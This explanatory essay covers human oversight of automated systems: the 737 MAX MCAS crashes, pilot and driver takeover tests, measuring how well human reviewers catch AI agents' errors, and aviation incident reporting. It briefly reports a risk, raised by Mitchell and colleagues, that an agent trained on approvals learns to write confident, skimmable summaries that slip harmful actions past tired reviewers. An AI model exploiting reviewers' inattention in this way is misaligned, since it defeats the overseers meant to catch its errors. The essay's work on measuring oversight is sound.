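On 28 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker ran from take-off until the end of the flight. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, and they trimmed it back up several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts.

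The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610, with a different crew and the same fault. The co-pilot asked a controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. After MCAS had acted twice, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped it, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered it each time until the last few, when they did not trim back far enough. The aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

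Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to describe the symptoms in the manual and to remind pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The order did not name MCAS.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The stick shaker started, and the left and right instruments disagreed. MCAS activated twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the order required. By then the aircraft was so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level, and the co-pilot found that manual trim was not working. The flight recorder showed brief electric trim movements about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the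 ground. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two accidents to 346.

The crews' contribution to the crashes is disputed. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the pilots' performance. For example, the engines had stayed at take-off thrust, and higher speed makes manual trim harder. This criticism may be fair, but Boeing's assessment was still unsound because it depended on a correct and immediate response. Three crews faced the same kind of failure, none responded that way, and two crashed.

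### What changed afterwards

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Two sensors are enough, even though comparing them cannot show which is wrong, because crews can fly the aircraft without MCAS. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling back. Pilots also have to practise handling the failure in a simulator. Before the accidents, pilots who already flew the previous 737 needed only a computer-based course.

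The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it require Boeing and the manufacturers of all other American airliners to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond promptly. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and then require manufacturers to use them. The last two recommendations were to set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require these systems on airliners. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB limited its recommendations to the assumptions and did not analyse what the pilots did.

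The 2020 law that reformed certification also required manufacturers to disclose more. The FAA's *N 8110.120* lists what they must disclose, including any handling problem that would break the rules if software didn't correct it, which is close to a description of MCAS. In 2022 Congress required Boeing to add to the MAX an independent check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. These changes should make competing alarms less of a problem.

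The FAA's 2024 guidance on safety assessments still lets analysts assume a correct response. In September 2025 the FAA issued a framework for aircraft automation that offers principles and common terms as an initial step and leaves the requirements for particular systems to later discussions. In December 2025 an industry group, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), published voluntary advice on choosing pilots for tests, but the advice does not include a required response time for those pilots.

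### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Each pilot flew with different amounts of automation, while an experienced colleague in the other seat carried out orders but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet most flew accurately that way. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one made no significant error.

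The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Visibly checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Compass heading wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
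| All airspeeds wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault quickly, but they had trouble working out what was wrong and responding. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. Those who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others.

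About every two minutes during normal flight, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also set off more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the correlation does not show that wandering minds cause skills to fade. Casner and colleagues also had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation, so they could not measure how much of the difficulty automation had caused.

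The finding about hand-eye skills may be too optimistic. In a larger 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Recent practice affected their precision more than years since flight school did, and long-haul pilots, who land far less often, flew less precisely. The studies show that practice matters, but their results differ on how soon a lack of it becomes a problem.

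### The effect of surprise

In an earlier experiment, Casner, Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies from their regular training, such as a stall. The pilots responded well and much alike when an emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were less suitable and varied greatly when it came unexpectedly. In 2017 Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from a stall, then tested each pilot with and without warning. The pilots had more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they had just practised it.

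Both experiments were small, but they matter to anyone who relies on training records. A good result in an announced exercise shows that the pilot knows the procedure, though it gives little indication of how long the pilot will take to realise that it is needed. The Air France co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in an announced exercise.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

Researchers have measured takeover times far more often in cars than in other automated systems. In these studies, the automation asks the driver to take control. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They reacted faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at another task.

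That average could mislead a designer. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take over at their own pace, with no emergency. The quickest took about 2 seconds and the slowest nearly 26. A car that gives everyone 5 seconds might suit most of them but would give some far too little time. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who had 5 seconds instead of 7 decided faster but generally drove worse.

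Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are back in control. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. A researcher who stops timing at the first touch of the wheel or the brake will therefore report a much shorter time than the driver needs to handle a difficult situation.

Most of these results come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and volunteers know that something is likely to happen. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment. People who drive for months without a failure will probably be slower than these averages. Airline pilots are better trained and normally have more time, so the figures do not apply to them, but the wide variation between individuals may well apply.

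### The case for keeping people in the job

Takeovers can succeed, and pilots deal with minor faults all the time. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends people more generally, applying Bainbridge's term to the engineers who try to improve human performance. These engineers tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability to remove, although training, procedures and automation would rarely work if people did not adapt them to the situation. The crew on the first Lion Air flight adapted when they tried the cutout switches, tested the result and kept flying with the stick shaker going. An identical aircraft with no one on board to improvise would probably have crashed. But a safety assessment can't rely on such improvisation, because two of the three crews did not manage it.

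Training helps if it prepares people for surprise. In 2018 Landman and colleagues trained two small groups of pilots on the same kinds of problem, one in a predictable order and the other through varied exercises they could not anticipate. The second group did better in a surprise test. This supports Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, since trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, which is easy to arrange where manual control is safe.

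Better displays and alarms also help. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the car used a sound or vibration than when it used only a visual signal or none. But an alarm can indicate a problem only if some component has detected it. A conventional computer can detect that two sensors disagree. When an opaque AI system gives a confident wrong answer, there may be nothing to trigger an alarm, and the operator then has to notice the error without help.

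The division of work between operator and computer also matters, and its effect depends on the situation. Bainbridge describes experiments in which people controlled a single task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another experiment, pilots with an autopilot planned further ahead when the aircraft had an emergency, but less far ahead when the difficulty lay in the conditions outside. In one study, computer help made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions as well. Designers therefore have to test a particular division of work with the people who will do it.

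### A takeover test

The tester should calculate how much time the hazard allows for a takeover and write it down before anyone enters the simulator. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to set the limit at whatever time the first crews achieve. The tester must also count a takeover as successful only once the aircraft is stable and safe, since a pilot who has pressed the disconnect button may still be flying toward a ridge.

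The operators in the test should resemble those who will use the system. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends including pilots with roughly the minimum hours for the aircraft as well as pilots with more than 3,000. Where language or culture could matter, the group should cover two or three backgrounds. Anyone who helped to design the system or plan the test should not take part, because they know what to expect. A manufacturer's test pilots are convenient and skilled, but they are a poor guide to how a tired crew with average training will respond. GAMA still allows some of them to stand in for airline pilots if they have flown for an airline and the aviation authority agrees.

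Every participant should get the same training as future users and no more. GAMA warns that if the briefing dwells on one alert, the crew will expect that failure. The tester should let a long, uneventful period pass before the failure and include some sessions in which nothing fails. Only a participant's first encounter with a failure should count towards the result, because later ones are no longer a surprise. GAMA also notes that repeated emergencies can tire pilots and damage their confidence, which is another reason to recruit more people and test each one less.

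The tester should introduce the cause of the failure and let the symptoms follow, so that the alerts are realistic. For MCAS, the tester would have fed the simulator a false angle-of-attack reading, which would have set off the stick shaker and the other alerts and moved the tailplane. Nobody can list all the causes of failure in a neural network, so the tester can instead replace the network's output with a wrong but plausible one, such as a false runway length, and give no alarm. Recordings of the crew's eyes, voices and actions will show which stage took longest, which will help determine whether to change the display, the training or the procedure.

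How many crews to test depends on what the result has to prove. GAMA suggests three to five, and more than three for designs that are very new or complex. That many can expose a serious flaw, but cannot show that slow responses are rare. If a fraction q of all crews would respond too late, the chance that n crews all pass anyway is:

(1 − q)^n.

If 1 crew in 5 would take over too late, there is still about a 1 in 3 chance that all five crews in a test will pass. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 crew in 20 would be too late, an assessor has to test 59 crews, and every one must succeed. An assessor who can test only five should not rely heavily on the takeover in the safety calculation.

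A design should pass only if the slowest plausible response is fast enough. If one representative crew takes 35 seconds when the hazard allows 25, the design fails, even if the average is 12. The tester may discard that result only for a reason unrelated to the design, such as a broken simulator, and not because the crew "should have known". The designers can then add a clearer alert, make the danger develop more slowly or let a verified fallback act first, and repeat the test with crews who have not seen the failure before.

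## Measuring whether reviewers catch an AI system's errors

Many people supervise AI systems only by reading what the system proposes, such as a refund, a diagnosis or a code change, and approving or rejecting it. A reviewer usually has more time than a pilot in an emergency, but has to make the same decision hundreds of times a day, and almost every proposal is harmless. Unlike a takeover test, which mostly measures response time, a test of a reviewer has to count the errors they catch and miss.

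### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer stops. Suppose an AI agent that manages customer accounts proposes 10,000 actions a week, and 50 of them would do harm. A team of reviewers spends 30 seconds on each action and stops 60 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

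| Actions per week | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 9,950 |
| Stopped | 30 | 199 |
| Approved | 20 | 9,751 |

The review takes about 83 hours a week, or two full-time jobs, and 20 harmful actions still go ahead. Only about 1 stop in 8 prevents harm, so colleagues waiting for approvals will probably complain about the other seven.

Overall accuracy is misleading here because somebody who approved everything unread would be right about 99.5 per cent of the actions, while the team is right about 97.8 per cent. The hit rate isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect one. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, assumes that harmful cases look more suspicious on average than harmless ones but that the two overlap. Reviewers can therefore catch more harm by becoming more suspicious, but they will also stop more harmless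 actions. On that model, if this team raised its hit rate to 90 per cent through suspicion alone, its needless stops would rise from about 200 a week to about 1,500. To catch more harm without more needless stops, the reviewers need better information or closer attention.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a mock baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) recounts. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when targets appear in no more than 1 image in 10, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of them.

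Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, and it is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that did not eliminate it, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Wandering attention is a likely cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches for rare and common targets among 60 members of the public and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

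The effect may differ in size between reading an agent's proposals and searching an image. But a company that tests its reviewers on examples of which half are faulty should expect a lower hit rate in service. Improving the AI can also lower reviewers' hit rate, because it makes harmful actions rarer. If harmful actions fell from 50 a week to 10 and the hit rate dropped from 60 to 40 per cent as a result, 6 harmful actions would go ahead each week instead of 20, but the same 83 hours of review would prevent 4 instead of 30.

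Automation bias adds to the problem because the reviewer starts from the machine's answer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training can reduce automation bias, but studies have found that it persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output.

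### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, and a person nearly always made the final decision. The researchers measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

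Whether people and an AI system did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and an AI system with 73 per cent, and together they managed 69 per cent. When the task was to classify birds in photographs, the AI system again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI system. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often adopt an AI system because it outperforms their staff.

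In October 2026, the same three researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), drawing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this analysis was exploratory and cannot establish a cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. Still, the overall pattern matches the one the researchers found by hand in 2024.

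Neither analysis shows that review is pointless, because most of the experiments scored average performance, so a trivial mistake could count as much as a disastrous one. A reviewer who wrongly blocks ten refunds but stops an agent from deleting the customer database has lowered average accuracy but done the company far more good than harm. An organisation has to measure how often its reviewers catch serious errors rather than assume that they do.

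### Explanations and over-reliance

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers spot mistakes. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis associated them with larger gains over people working alone. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another experiment, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

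These findings can all be true, because an explanation can improve average results and still make people miss more errors. Suppose that an AI system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and that explanations make a reviewer more trusting in general:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Total mistakes | 230 | 115 |

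In this invented case, the explanations halve the reviewer's total mistakes, but the reviewer lets through 40 per cent more of the AI's errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors do. A supplier who claims that explanations help should therefore show separate results for cases where the AI was wrong.

### Skill loss among people who use AI

Reviewers also need to be able to do the task themselves, and using AI may weaken that ability. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) examines the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They compared how often doctors found at least one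 adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. One strength of the study is that it measured an outcome that matters to patients. But it did not randomise them, so a difference in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature and found no other direct evidence of skill loss. The study is a good reason to keep measuring what doctors can do unaided, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

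### The case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having someone click "approve". Others require officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that all three kinds depend on people knowing when to override an algorithm, and that people mostly don't. They often override algorithms when they should not, and follow them when they should override.

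Green also argues that such rules do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will offend again. The court still allowed judges to consider the score if they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is reason to show a judge the score only if it may change some sentences, and in that case its errors matter. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

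The rules also shift blame onto the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The suppliers blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, saying that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet its leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had put its error rate at 96 per cent. The detective was in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, like the operators at Three Mile Island. Measuring the hit rate makes such blame harder to justify. A company that knows its reviewers catch 60 per cent of harmful actions has accepted that the other 40 per cent will go ahead, and it cannot fairly treat each miss as a reviewer's personal failure.

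In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look good. They point out that European data protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision is fully automated, so an organisation has a reason to add a human even if that person has no effect on the decision.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the criticism to agents. Users of an agent pursue their own goal while approving actions that arrive faster than they can assess them, and after a while they approve without reading. Mitchell and colleagues agree with Bainbridge that supervising automation erodes the skills it requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, every harmful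 action that a tired user approves counts as a success, and the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts on the user's behalf, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Part of their evidence comes from users' own accounts and early studies, so they have not shown how quickly oversight degrades or whether it degrades for everyone. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not measure it.

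### The reply from designers of oversight

Researchers who design oversight accept much of this criticism but blame how organisations set up the job. Gaube and colleagues say that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people, train them, and give them time and suitable tools. It also needs other people to look for problems, such as bias, that show only across many decisions.

How reviewers check the work also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously. The researchers recorded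 participants' experiences in these workshops but not how many errors they caught, so the results don't prove that the preferred methods catch more errors.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents. It describes human approval of every action as impossible and recommends that people decide at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is. In the example of the customer accounts, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. If reviewers spend three minutes on each of the 1,000 and catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones, they work 50 hours instead of 83. Four irreversible harmful actions go ahead, along with ten that the company can undo once it notices them. Harmful actions make up 4 per cent of what the reviewers see instead of 0.5 per cent, which should also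 make them easier to catch.

The *Singapore Consensus* would let developers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. That is sensible only if somebody knows what share of the agent's errors reviewers catch, because reviewers who stop very few actions may have a reliable agent or may be missing most of its errors.

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that good judgement depends on other people. Professionals learn by asking colleagues questions and arguing with them, and they may do this less when a machine gives them a confident answer. A company could therefore have reviewers discuss difficult cases every week.

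Green would also keep people involved, but an agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that people can oversee it. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both think oversight can sometimes work. Green wants proof before anyone relies on it, which is right when mistakes are serious because it puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system. But Green also argues that even perfect review would not make an unjust use of AI acceptable, and showing that reviewers catch errors does not address that objection.

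In September 2026, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the presence of a human is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view rather than simply follow the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the permission, power and time to act on that view.

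In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that large technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and says responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. These are only recommendations, and the government's deadline for responding passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

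### Measuring a reviewer in service

An organisation should first decide what hit rate it needs. If H harmful actions are likely each week and it can tolerate M of them going ahead, the required hit rate is:

1 − M / H.

If there are 50 harmful actions a week and no more than 5 can get through, reviewers have to catch at least 90 per cent. The team in the example catches 60 per cent, so it misses 20 a week.

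Rechecking a random sample of approved actions is a slow way to discover this. Only 20 of the 9,771 approved actions are harmful, so an auditor who rechecked 500 would expect to find one. Airports use a faster method, Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

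A company can test reviewers of AI output by planting known errors among the real proposals. Software must block any planted error from being carried out, even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. The errors should resemble real ones, including well-written and plausible ones, and someone other than the reviewers should choose them. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 90 per cent, they would have to catch every one of 29 planted errors.

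Planted errors may also help reviewers catch real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of 250 images. Those who also saw 50 extra images scattered among the others, each containing a T and followed by feedback, found more of the Ts in the original images with hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra images contained it. However, in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms as well as hits, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image. It is therefore safer to treat planted errors mainly as a measurement. If they do keep reviewers alert, the hit rate may fall from its measured level once the company stops planting them.

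Records of how long reviewers take and how often they override the AI can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend less and less time while approving as much as before, or spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Overrides may fall because the AI has improved or because reviewers have stopped checking, and planting errors can show which. A minimum number of overrides would be a poor target, since a reviewer could meet it by rejecting actions at random.

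This monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people change their behaviour to suit whatever their employer measures. A reviewer who must spend at least 30 seconds on each action can wait 30 seconds and then click "approve". It helps if employers use the results to improve the job and not to set pay.

Reviewers also need independent evidence, such as the bank's own record of a payment that an agent proposes to refund. For important cases, reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the AI's. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who handle reports of child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. When a fault produced wrong scores, the staff overrode many of them. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which may be why they did better than the people in many of Green's other examples.

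These tests measure only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. When a new kind of real error is discovered, the company should add similar errors to the test. It should also keep the test results out of the AI's training data, so that training does not make the AI more likely to produce errors that reviewers tend to miss.

If one reviewer's hit rate falls below the required level, that reviewer may need a break, different work or practice without the AI. If the whole team's rate is too low, telling everybody to be more careful will not be enough. The company should stop counting review as a safeguard and restrict what the AI can do until reviewers pass the test again, for instance by blocking irreversible actions or having a conventional program enforce fixed limits.

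## Reporting incidents and acting on the reports

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody has already thought of. Other mistakes appear when people use the system, and if nobody can inspect its internals, there may be no earlier chance to find them. After a failure, engineers who can read the code can usually work out which other situations would trigger the same fault. Developers of a large neural network cannot count on doing that, so they depend more on observing it in use and on reports of what similar systems have done elsewhere.

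Systems in service also accumulate far more running time than any test programme provides. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million flight hours. One test aircraft flying day and night would need about 1,100 years to fly that long, but 6,000 airliners each flying ten hours a day would need less than six months. The airliners, however, have passengers on board when the fault appears. A report comes too late for them, but it can protect later flights if it reaches somebody who can correct the fault.

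### Aviation's four channels

Mandatory reports cover the most serious events. American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain incidents, such as a flight control failure or a fire in flight. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about dangerous defects within 24 hours of identifying them. In the European Union, pilots, mechanics and controllers must report any event on an official list within 72 hours.

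Confidential voluntary reports cover smaller events, including mistakes that only the person who made them knows about. Recorded flight data can reveal what the crew did not notice or did not want to report. Many airlines copy the recordings of ordinary flights and use software to search them for events such as unusually steep approaches. European rules require this for large aircraft. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA promises not to use an airline's own data to punish it, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The recordings show what the aircraft did but rarely why, so airlines still need the crew's account.

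The fourth channel is independent investigation. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A pilot who expects punishment has good reason to say little, and investigators looking for a culprit may stop once they have found one. The NTSB is separate from the FAA, the regulator, so it can criticise both the FAA and the airline. After a hearing on the November 2025 crash of UPS Flight 2976, the NTSB (2026) promised that its board would publicly consider a final report containing its analysis, the probable cause and safety recommendations. American law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but they have to establish fault separately.

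### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

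The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA did so because it recognised that people would not trust an agency that could also punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976 with FAA funding.

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report with NASA, which received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of these, private and other general aviation pilots filed 1,418, and flight attendants filed 1,302. Mechanics filed only 260. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

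According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for clarification. They then cut off the strip with the reporter's name and send it back as proof of filing, remove all other identifying details, and destroy the original. Several reports about one event become a single record. Selected records go into a public database.

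Reporters get limited protection from penalties. The FAA can still find that they broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if they meet all of these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

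This gives a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude a strong reason to report it the same week, but does not protect a pilot who flies too low for fun.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it. It sent 36 in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports. In one case from 2023, an alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and the FAA arranged to correct them. In another, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA cannot order any of these corrections, so an alert works only if its recipient acts on it.

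The system also has too few staff for its workload. Linda Connell, then its director, told InvestigateWest that a staff of about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20 per cent, and that funding had been flat since 1997. It's hard to show that more money would save lives, because nobody can count the accidents that reports have prevented.

### Why report counts are not failure rates

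The number of reports depends on people as well as on machines:

reports = events × share of events that people report.

If a fault occurs 100 times in a year and crews report 10 per cent of cases, there are 10 reports. If it occurs 50 times the next year and crews report 40 per cent, there are 20. Reports have doubled although the fault has become half as common. Even a complete count has to be divided by the number of flights or hours to give a rate. ASRS intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 mainly because the pandemic had stopped so many flights.

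By 2023 the number of reports was back up to 106,087. NASA saw the rise as a good sign, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It may have been, but more flights or more hazards would also have raised the number. Protection from penalties skews the figures further, because people gain more by reporting events in which they broke a rule. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the reports as a statistically valid sample when they are not.

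A single report can still prove that a hazard exists, as with the two contradictory charts. An airline can estimate how often something happens from flight data, which cover every recorded flight whether or not anybody complained.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark on autopilot when its nose dropped, and the crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the first official account, reports that the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened while control was passing between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

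At first the problem looked like a single broken part. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) described a report, filed within a week, that attributed the descent to one of the ELACs. Mechanics had replaced the unit, and the aircraft was carrying passengers again. If the matter had ended there, every other A320 with the same software would have kept flying with it.

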